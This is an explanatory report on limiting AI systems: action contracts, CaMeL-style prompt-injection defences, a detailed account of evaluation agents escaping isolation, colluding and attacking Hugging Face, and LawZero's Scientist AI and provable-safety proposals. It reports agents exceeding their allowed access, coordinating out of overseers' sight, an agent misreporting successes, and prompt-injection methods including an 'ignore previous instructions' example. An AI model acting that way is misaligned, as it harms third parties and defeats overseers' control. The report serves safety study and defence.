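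The operator could make checking easier by trying the settings at one substation first, or by asking another AI system to look for flaws, though the second system may miss the same flaws as the first. Karnofsky's tool would also list other actions that score well, so the operator could choose a slightly worse plan that engineers understand. An advice-only limit therefore works well for plans that someone can check in a reasonable time, and becomes less useful as plans take longer to check.

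A lot of the advice people get from AI today is code, and they often run it without reading every line. Once the code is running, its only limits are those of the account and computer it runs on, so it makes sense to put the limits there.

### Typed action contracts

An agent with fixed permissions acts without a person approving every step, but ordinary software outside the model decides which actions go through. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, describe such a system for business software. Each permitted operation has a typed action contract, which specifies what inputs the operation takes, who may use it, how to check the inputs and which code carries it out. A request to create a client record goes through these steps:

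1. The business application works out which actions the current user may perform and shows the model only those. If a permission check breaks down, the application leaves that action off the list.
2. The model interprets the request and proposes an action from the list, with inputs in the required form.
3. The control layer checks the permission again, looks for missing information and applies the same validation rules that human users face.
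4. If a request could refer to several records, the layer asks which one. "Update John's phone number" changes nothing until the user picks one of three clients called John.
5. For sensitive or multi-step work, the layer shows the planned actions and waits for a person to confirm them.
6. The application's own code carries out the action within that user's workspace. The model never has direct access to the database.

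Sohail and Haider tested the design on 25 scenarios in one application, deliberately using a fairly weak model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They compared the full system with a version that had no permission filtering, validation or confirmation step. The full system completed 23 scenarios and stopped safely on the other two. The version without these safeguards completed 17 and twice changed the wrong record. In both cases the user had permission to make the change and the input was well formed, so the application's remaining checks did not block it.

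The restrictions seem to have made the system more useful. Specific error messages helped the model correct its inputs, while the version without the restrictions retried after generic errors or reported successes that hadn't happened. Both versions were 13 to 18 times faster than manual work, but the manual times came from industry benchmarks, not from people doing the same tasks.

This was a small test, and the designers ran it themselves. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, zero unsafe actions in 25 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The system's structure is better evidence of safety than the trials, because the model can't select "delete client" if it isn't on the list, however capable or error-prone the model is. Sohail and Haider distinguish limits of this kind, which code enforces every time, from checks such as spotting an ambiguous name,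 which may miss cases.

Their way of combining safety and usefulness suits ordinary business errors better than catastrophes:

safety-adjusted utility = share of tasks completed × (1 − share of unsafe executions)

The full system scores 0.92 and the stripped one about 0.63. But a system that completed every task and acted unsafely 5% of the time would score 0.95, more than either. That rate of unsafe actions may be acceptable for phone numbers in a client database, but not for a power grid.

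The design also assumes that the model is unreliable, not that it is looking for gaps in the contracts. It does little to stop outsiders from influencing which permitted actions the model chooses.

### Separating instructions from data

Agents read emails, web pages and documents that strangers may have written. These sources can contain instructions, and a model may follow them as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection. Training a model to ignore such instructions helps but does not guarantee that it will.

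CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), enforces the separation outside the model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a work chat and tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm:

1. A privileged language model sees the user's request but none of the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
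2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chat messages.
3. A quarantined language model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits these labels.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or blocks the action.

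A hostile instruction in the chat can't add a new step, because the program is already written and the model that wrote it doesn't receive the chat. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so CaMeL needs labels and policies as well as two models. A policy might forbid sending confidential files to an address that came from an untrusted source.

The main test was AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the protected agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one.

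CaMeL provides finer control than a sandbox, which is a computing environment separated from other systems. A sandbox typically allows or forbids a whole channel, such as email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if email is allowed, sensitive data can leave in a plausible-looking email. CaMeL can permit one email and block another depending on where their contents came from.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and its protection depends on people writing good policies. Nikolaou and colleagues note that these policies can block some unsafe actions even when the plan itself is bad. But CaMeL separates instructions from data to defend against outsiders. If the privileged model had an unintended goal, that separation wouldn't stop it from writing a harmful program, and only the policies could block the program's actions.

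### From single actions to sequences

Suppose a hospital lets a security agent disconnect computers from its network. Disconnecting one infected laptop is sensible and easy to reverse. But by repeating that permitted action 2,000 times, the agent could cut off every computer in the hospital. Reviewers can't prevent this by checking every possible sequence, because ten permitted actions can form a trillion 12-step sequences.

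The limit therefore has to apply to the sequence of actions. A simple counter could stop the agent from keeping more than five computers disconnected at once. Other rules concern order, such as requiring approval before any disconnection. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step to CaMeL that checks the agent's program against such rules before the agent acts. Their software converts the program into a map of possible states and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the model receives that path as feedback and can revise the program. This is a small case of formal proof. It errs on the side of caution, rejecting some safe programs because the map includes paths that could never occur.

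Checking one agent's program isn't enough when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on data. A planted instruction caused the system to send job applicants' details to an outsider. The system had lost track of which text was untrusted when one agent passed it to another.

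The team also proved a more general result. Under a mild assumption, a system of two or more agents lacks CaMeL's guarantee whenever one of its tools returns untrusted data, even if every agent has the guarantee on its own. They then built an extension that keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate channels as they pass between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the results were:

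| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL extended across agents | 0.0% |

Most of the practical benefit came from protecting each agent separately. The extension adds the missing guarantee, which matters more against attackers who look for the remaining gap than against a fixed set of test attacks. It made the agents somewhat less useful, but across the five models Peters-Gill and colleagues tried, the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest.

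### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented failure of a limit on actions. It happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI (2026), in its first disclosure, said such tests run in a "highly isolated environment". The agents had no direct internet access and could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service.

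The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

Both kinds of isolation failed. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, breaking into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI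 later reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, so enforcement of the limit failed. But METR found that they could communicate using only the ordinary permissions for installing packages. In that case the limit worked as written, and the permitted actions allowed more than the designers had realised.

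OpenAI's technical report makes a similar point about security reviews. Reviewers who assess weaknesses, credentials and permissions separately can miss a route that an agent could create by combining them. This is the same problem as in the hospital case, but there are far more kinds of action here, and nobody can list them all.

Once the boundary had failed, little else prevented agents from joining the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that were already communicating before the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the activity was outside their task. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others.

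People could have stopped the tests at any time, but they missed or underestimated the warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Heavy agent activity knocked out the package service on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. Another alert on 19 July led to the investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face. An off switch, such as the one in Mateusz's second safeguard, is of little use if its operators don't understand what they are seeing.

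Experts disagree about how much the incident counts against containment in general. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has audited systems used in nuclear plants. Khlaaf says that an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed off, and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. However, an anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that it is impossible to patch everything "a creative AI can do". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

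Khlaaf's point seems right about this case. The incident is strong evidence against relying on one software boundary with an opening in it, but much weaker evidence about a computer with no network connection. Many useful agents need openings, though. A coding agent has to install packages, and a research assistant has to read the web, so physical isolation would rule out much of what people want agents for.

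OpenAI's changes mostly shrink the set of permitted actions and add further barriers around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe several:

- OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the incident happened.
- High-risk agents run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. They may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled cache for work that needs it.
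- Automated monitors must read the reasoning of the more capable models during all training and testing that involves tools.
- After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them after studying the incident, and METR's remit did not include assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

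In a September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security matter, and later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible, so that less depends on the boundary.

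The tighter limits have drawbacks. OpenAI said in July that its new controls would slow its research, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack using leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

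## Predictors trained to have no goals

Restricting a system's actions doesn't change its goals, so even a system that only answers questions could use its answers to steer people. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system with no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal that June to develop it.

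The 2025 design has two parts. One generates theories that would explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. People would use the system to speed up science, check what untrusted agents propose to do, and research how to build more intelligent AI safely. The proposal's boldest claim is that more computing power would make the system safer as well as more accurate, because its training has a single best solution, an honest one, and more computing power brings the system closer to it.

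This argument appeared in the proposal without equations. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) supply the mathematics for one component, the Predictor, which only assigns probabilities to statements.

### Predicting an agent and being one

A detective can work out where a burglar will strike next without wanting to rob anyone. In the same way, the Predictor should be able to forecast plans, lies and manipulation, and even the effects of its own answers, without choosing those answers for their effects.

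*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to limit affordances and goal-directedness while letting intelligence grow. The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Gravity is not goal-directed, because an apple falls the same way whether or not someone is under the tree.

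A good predictor of agents still contains much of what an agent needs. Bengio (2025) accepts in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a program could repeatedly ask the Predictor what a skilled agent would do to reach some goal, and then carry out the answers. The goal would come from the program, where people can see it. The design is meant to prevent agency that nobody asked for, and people who don't want an agent can avoid asking such questions.

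### From text to probabilities

Because a language model can pick up goals from the human writing it imitates, LawZero wants to change both the training data and what the model learns to output.

Before training, software sorts the data into facts and "communication acts". Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the false statement "the Earth is flat" becomes the true statement "this website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat". If many more web pages said the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor should mainly learn more about the people making it.

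For every record of the form "source S claimed X", the truth of X is a hidden variable that the Predictor has to infer. During training, the Predictor must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim. Without this rule, it would get little practice at judging facts outside science and mathematics, because most human writing consists of claims. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain many of these claims, since a single fact about a chemical can account for hundreds of reports about it.

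The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after taking all the data into account. For one claim from one source, the rule is:

P(X is true, given that S claimed X) = P(S claims X if X is true) × P(X is true) ÷ P(S claims X)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of new drugs work, and that a company reports success for 80% of drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. It then reports success for 0.08 + 0.18 = 26% of all drugs, so the probability that a drug works after one such report is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%. If an independent laboratory with the same reporting rates also reports success, the probability rises to 64%. A newspaper article that copies the company's report leaves it at 31%, so each record needs to include its source. A system that imitated company reports would learn how often companies announce success, not how often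 drugs work.

The real Predictor has to do this for any statement in ordinary language. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor might assign 5%. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements, so a neural network approximates it. Its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, reaches zero only if every answer matches the posterior. "Honest" here means only that the answers follow from the data and starting assumptions, regardless of what effects the answers will have, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

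The 2026 paper states what the sorting software must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. This omission matters because the Predictor treats anything labelled a fact as certain. The paper recommends treating doubtful records as claims, which is the safest default.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes reasons. For a mathematical conjecture, it might suggest the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of reasons. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that the Explainer, which they call the generator, doesn't have to be neutral and can suggest misleading arguments, as long as the Predictor evaluates them properly.

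Finally, a scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail, comparing the risk of a harmful event if it releases the answer with the risk if it withholds it. The paper measures risk in log-odds, which for a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

excess risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

In an example from LawZero, someone asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate will lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 0.1%, the excess in log-odds would be −0.85 − (−6.91) = 6.06. The scaffold would return "noprediction" because this is above the threshold, which might be 1.

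The rule works when withholding an answer is the safe option. It is less suitable when a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact, and the authors say such cases need separate analysis.

### Training without feedback from consequences

A predictor can be accurate and still steer events, as when an oracle's forecast of a bank failure causes the failure. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

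Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any incentive for a Predictor to influence events through its answers. Training may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or would be expected to cause, once people use them. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best, since that version may have succeeded by influencing events. Training can still include questions about consequences, because answers are scored only on how well they agree with the posterior from a fixed set of data.

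Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The chance of a step right equals the Predictor's forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A Predictor that favoured position 10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. This would drive the marker to 10 and keep it nearby, and every forecast would be perfectly accurate.

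The example rules this out by considering a mirror image of the future in which left and right trade places. The starting assumptions give no reason to treat the two futures differently, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them alike. Define the pull at position z as the announced probability of a step right, minus one half. The condition is then:

pull(−z) = −pull(z)

The condition requires zero pull at position 0 and opposite pulls at −5 and 5. The Predictor that favours 10 fails both requirements because it has a pull of 0.25 at position 0 and pulls right at both −5 and 5.

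However, a Predictor that always pushes the marker towards 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. A second example rules this out by bending the line into a circle and starting the marker at a random point, so that no position is special.

In the general definition, any reshuffling of future events can replace the mirror, provided it leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. The paper proves that no such reshuffling affects the exact posterior. It requires the training process to treat a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike, but it doesn't require a half-trained Predictor to be unaffected by reshuffling, because its errors will inevitably be lopsided. The paper describes the requirement on training as strong and hard to verify by watching behaviour.

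The random walk therefore shows what a perfectly invariant Predictor couldn't do, but the only assurance about a real one would be that nothing in training pushed it towards steering. The protection also depends on how many suitable symmetries the world contains, which the paper doesn't analyse. An outcome such as an AI company gaining more computing power has no obvious mirror image, since past events may already make it more likely than the alternative.

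### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if nothing in training rewards steering, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. Designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. The theorem is:

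probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms are defined using loss bands, which are groups of Predictors with about the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in any band. The bands are needed because training moves towards low loss, and dangerous Predictors could be rare overall yet common among accurate ones.

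Suppose R_shell is one in a billion. If C_bad is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The bound follows because the dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and therefore on average. The theorem holds for any finite C_bad, so whether it is reassuring depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, which the authors acknowledge nobody can directly compute in practice.

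They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. In the 2025 talk, Bengio made the same point using the game of Go. A player moving at random, with a 1% chance of finding each of 100 good moves, would have a 10^−200 chance of finding them all.

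An appendix adds a geometric argument. Suppose a Predictor answers a million queries, 10,000 of which matter for the harm, and its errors are equally likely to point in any direction. On average, 1% of the total squared error falls on those 10,000 queries. By the paper's formula, the chance that 2% or more falls on them is below one in 10^849.

These numbers are tiny only if errors are spread out. A neural network uses the same parameters for many queries, so one flaw can cause many mistakes. If 1% of the Predictors in a band failed to recognise slow emotional manipulation, that flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes in the chatbot example, and the dangerous share would then be about 1%.

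The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors coincide with common ones. It responds in part that training must include many questions about harm, so such a blind spot would increase the loss. But R_shell is the worst case over all bands, including those with high loss, so moving the flawed Predictors to a higher-loss band doesn't reduce it. A more detailed bound in the appendix handles this better because it weights each band by how often training lands there.

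The case for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could favour them only if they happened to correlate with something it does respond to, such as the direction in which the loss falls fastest. One proposed test is to compare Predictors with similar loss and see whether such features correlate with being dangerous. A strong correlation would weaken the case for a small C_bad.

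### Inner optimisers

An inner optimiser is a network that has learned, as a by-product of training, to search for outputs that serve a goal of its own. It's the hardest case for the argument from rarity, because a single goal could coordinate thousands of mistakes that would otherwise have to line up by chance.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the mistakes doesn't matter. A hidden optimiser would either be detectable in the Explainer's reasons or produce a sustained pattern of wrong harm estimates, and the bound covers any such pattern. This is true by definition, but the size of the bound remains in doubt. A Predictor that can forecast a clever strategist must contain something that works out strategies, and the mathematics doesn't show how easily training could connect that part to the Predictor's own answers.

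A network that could tell when it was being trained would be particularly worrying. An experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page suggests that existing language models could do this. The team switched off some internal signals or added random noise while models with 8 to 32 billion parameters processed a chosen sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used the first method, called dropout, during training, so a model might in principle treat it as a sign that it is being trained. The experiment didn't involve a Scientist AI Predictor, and detecting a disturbance is very different from exploiting it.

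### What the mathematics establishes

The 2026 paper mixes theorems with informal arguments and labels them differently. The main claims stand as follows:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved for any finite C_bad |
| Confident errors become rare with enough training | Proved, assuming the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask |
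| R_shell is small | Argued from the need for coordinated mistakes |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of rewards for consequences |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal support |
| The exact posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and in need of checking for each use |

The guardrail judges one answer at a time, but many acceptable answers can add up to a serious risk. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add together. After 1,000 answers, the odds are about 22,000 times as high, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. The hospital example in the discussion of permitted actions shows the same problem. A designer could set a limit on the system's total risk and divide it among the answers, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

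The paper also gives a weaker result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. As computing increases without limit, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as the posterior would be. This result doesn't establish how safe a Predictor is after any finite amount of training.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

The 2025 proposal dealt with self-fulfilling predictions by having the system answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't affect the world. This removes the opportunity to steer events but makes some forecasts wrong, because people react to them. The 2026 design instead has the Predictor estimate how likely the event is if the system announces probability q. The scaffold then looks for a value of q that matches the estimate.

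Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if announced. Suppose depositors will stay calm if the system puts a bank's chance of failing below 20%, and the true chance will then be 2%. If it announces 20% or more, they will panic, and the true chance will be 95%. Forecasts of 2% and 95% are equally accurate. In an ordinary system, a hidden preference could determine which one is announced, but here the scaffold must choose by a written rule that people can examine, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm.

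In other cases, no forecast matches the risk that results from announcing it. For example, the authorities might close an icy road only if the system announces a crash risk of at least 50%, when the true risk is 5% if they close it and 80% if they don't. The paper suggests that the scaffold could choose the forecast with the smallest mismatch, which here is just under 50%. The road would then stay open with an 80% risk. The guardrail wouldn't necessarily block this forecast, since the risk would also be 80% without a forecast. A rule based on safety would choose 50% or more and get the road closed, but the scaffold would then be deliberately announcing an inaccurate forecast to influence people. The design makes this dilemma visible but doesn't resolve it.

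The method also depends on accurate answers to questions about announcements the system never makes. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

### Knowledge the model cannot put into words

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned instead of what people would say. For example, a network might have detected signs that a bridge will collapse but still answer, as a typical engineer would, that the bridge is sound.

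Bengio's partial answer is that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident answers should be reliable, though it may answer "unknown" even when its network contains relevant knowledge. That can be enough for a guardrail, which can block any action unless the Predictor confidently answers that the risk is low. Questions about future events have no certain answer yet, so Bengio would have the guardrail ask instead whether the posterior probability of collapse is below 1%, which is definitely true or false given the data.

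A Predictor that is often uncertain would block many harmless actions, so the method may greatly reduce usefulness. Its guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinite training, so after any finite amount there may be rare questions on which the Predictor gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

The Explainer helps by stating reasons in ordinary language, which then feed into the answer. Training penalises sets of reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge the network can't express as statements could still escape this check, but they argue that it would be dangerous only if it caused coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on C_bad and R_shell.

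When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of hidden variables could drift. For example, "this bridge is safe" might come to mean "people would call this bridge safe". The Predictor could then give consistent and well-calibrated probabilities for the wrong claim. The proposed tests for such drift are to ask the same question in different words and languages, and to check that the Predictor doesn't accept contradictory statements.

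### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers one danger, which is that the Predictor itself acts as if it had a hidden goal. Several others fall outside it:

- **Honest mistakes.** If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior will miss it too. The theorem uses that same posterior to judge what is dangerous, so it wouldn't register the problem.
- **Misuse.** People could put accurate predictions to harmful ends, and whoever chooses the data or the prior could try to engineer a harmful target.
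- **Adversarial queries and poisoned data.** The sorting step should help here, because a web page saying "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that someone wrote those words. The authors expect this to give partial protection but haven't shown how much.
- **Larger systems.** The guarantee covers a single Predictor. It doesn't extend to several interacting Predictors or to agents built on top of one.

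The last two gaps matter most for the guardrail, which is the use LawZero plans to develop first. An untrusted agent can keep proposing plans until the guardrail approves one. If the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. This can happen even if the Predictor has no goal. Bengio said in the 2025 talk that designers would also have to make sure agents don't attack the guardrail in this way.

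*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of a wider system, which would also need independent verification and operational controls. Bengio has also put more emphasis on agents. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that earlier presentations had focused too much on safe oracles when the world is demanding agents. In the short term, he wants to use the Predictor to improve the monitors that companies already place around their agents.

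### Criticism and evidence

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, argues that a successful system could bring back the original problem. If asked how to cure cancer, it might recommend building an agent to find a cure. The 2026 Predictor wouldn't write such a plan itself, but it could truthfully say that the plan would probably work. Preventing that would depend on whether the designers had named the right harm and whether the Predictor foresaw it.

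The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to take it. A randomised trial could settle the matter, but more data of the same kind won't. This objection seems too strong, because the training data would include trials that people have already run. As one commenter on the post points out, it also helps to know that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right about causes.

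Gwern argued that agents learn faster because they choose their own experiments, and the Predictor does give up that advantage. When two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions and doesn't look for a test that would distinguish them. In the 2026 paper's design, the scaffold can search databases and run tools to make up for this, but that moves some agency into a part of the system that the safety argument doesn't cover.

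Another criticism is that a predictor trained on human writing would reproduce the malicious characters in it. Recording text as claims is meant to prevent this, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

So far the case is almost entirely theoretical. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The paper proposes experiments but reports none. In one, researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the search might miss some, so finding none wouldn't prove the claim. In another, researchers would further train an existing language model with the new method to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

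In July 2026, LawZero (2026) said that computing power donated by Nvidia would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a sympathetic article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

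## Proofs that a system stays within limits

The bound on dangerous Predictors contains two quantities that nobody can compute. In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues gave the name Guaranteed Safe AI to a family of proposals that aim for guarantees an outsider can check. These guarantees concern a system's effects, so in principle they would hold even if the system had bad goals.

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They argue that tests alone can't do the same for advanced AI, partly because conditions can change after the tests end. A self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely, but other drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

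### World model, specification and verifier

This kind of guarantee has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks, with a proof or a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

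Without a world model, a verifier can only compare a system's inputs with its outputs. It could show that a medical program never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug. To show that the recommended dose won't harm the patient, it would also need a description of how the drug affects patients.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every possible input. The next strongest is a sound bound, which is a number that the true probability of failure can't exceed, such as one in a million. The weakest form that still qualifies is an estimate of such a bound that becomes exact as computing power grows without limit, but may be too low at any given moment. All three guarantees hold only relative to the world model.

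Dalrymple and colleagues also rank ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | No explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to express | A complete encoding of everything people might want |
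| Verifier (levels 0–10) | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale, where the people checking a system at least know how much remains unchecked. Most of the tests AI companies currently run fall well below that level.

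Designers can combine an exact model of a robot's motors with a looser model of the people around it. People are too complicated to predict precisely, so the model can list everything a person might do, and the verifier then checks that the system is safe in every case. A car's model, for example, might allow any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment. The guarantee would be strong, but the car might have to drive very slowly through town.

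The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the strongest version of this approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They regard proof as the only path to controllable general AI and want an unbroken chain of proofs from the laws of physics up to whole industries. Chips would run only programs that came with proofs of safety. DNA synthesis machines and drones would work under the same rule, so that a terrorist's plan would fail at every stage.

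### A battery with a certified controller

A small example shows how the three components fit together. Suppose an AI system controls a battery whose charge must stay between 10 and 90 units. At each step, the system can raise or lower the charge by up to 10 units, and unpredictable demand moves it by up to 5 more in either direction:

next charge = current charge + action + disturbance

This equation and the limit of 5 on disturbances make up the world model. The specification is that the charge always stays between 10 and 90. The verifier approves an action if the largest disturbance in either direction would still leave the charge in that range, so the current charge plus the action must be between 15 and 85.

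With the charge at 85, the verifier certifies doing nothing, because the result will lie between 80 and 90. It rejects adding even 1 unit, which could take the charge to 91. If the charge reaches 90, the system must remove at least 5 units, which it can do because it can remove up to 10. The same reasoning works at the bottom of the range. Every permitted charge therefore has a certified action that leads to another permitted charge, so a system that takes only certified actions will stay in range forever. If the system could move the charge by only 4 units per step, nobody could prove this, because a long run of 5-unit upward disturbances would raise the charge by at least 1 unit per step until it passed 90.

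Now suppose real disturbances sometimes reach 8. The charge is at 85, the system does nothing, as certified, and the charge rises to 93, which is unsafe. The proof is still valid, because it only established that the charge stays in range if disturbances never exceed 5.

### Three gaps between a proof and safety

The world model in that case was wrong. Once engineers know the true figure, they can replace 5 with 8. The certified range then shrinks to 18–82, and at 85 the system must remove at least 3 units. The owner gets less use out of the battery, but the guarantee holds. If disturbances could exceed 10, no controller could provide a guarantee, because the system couldn't cancel them.

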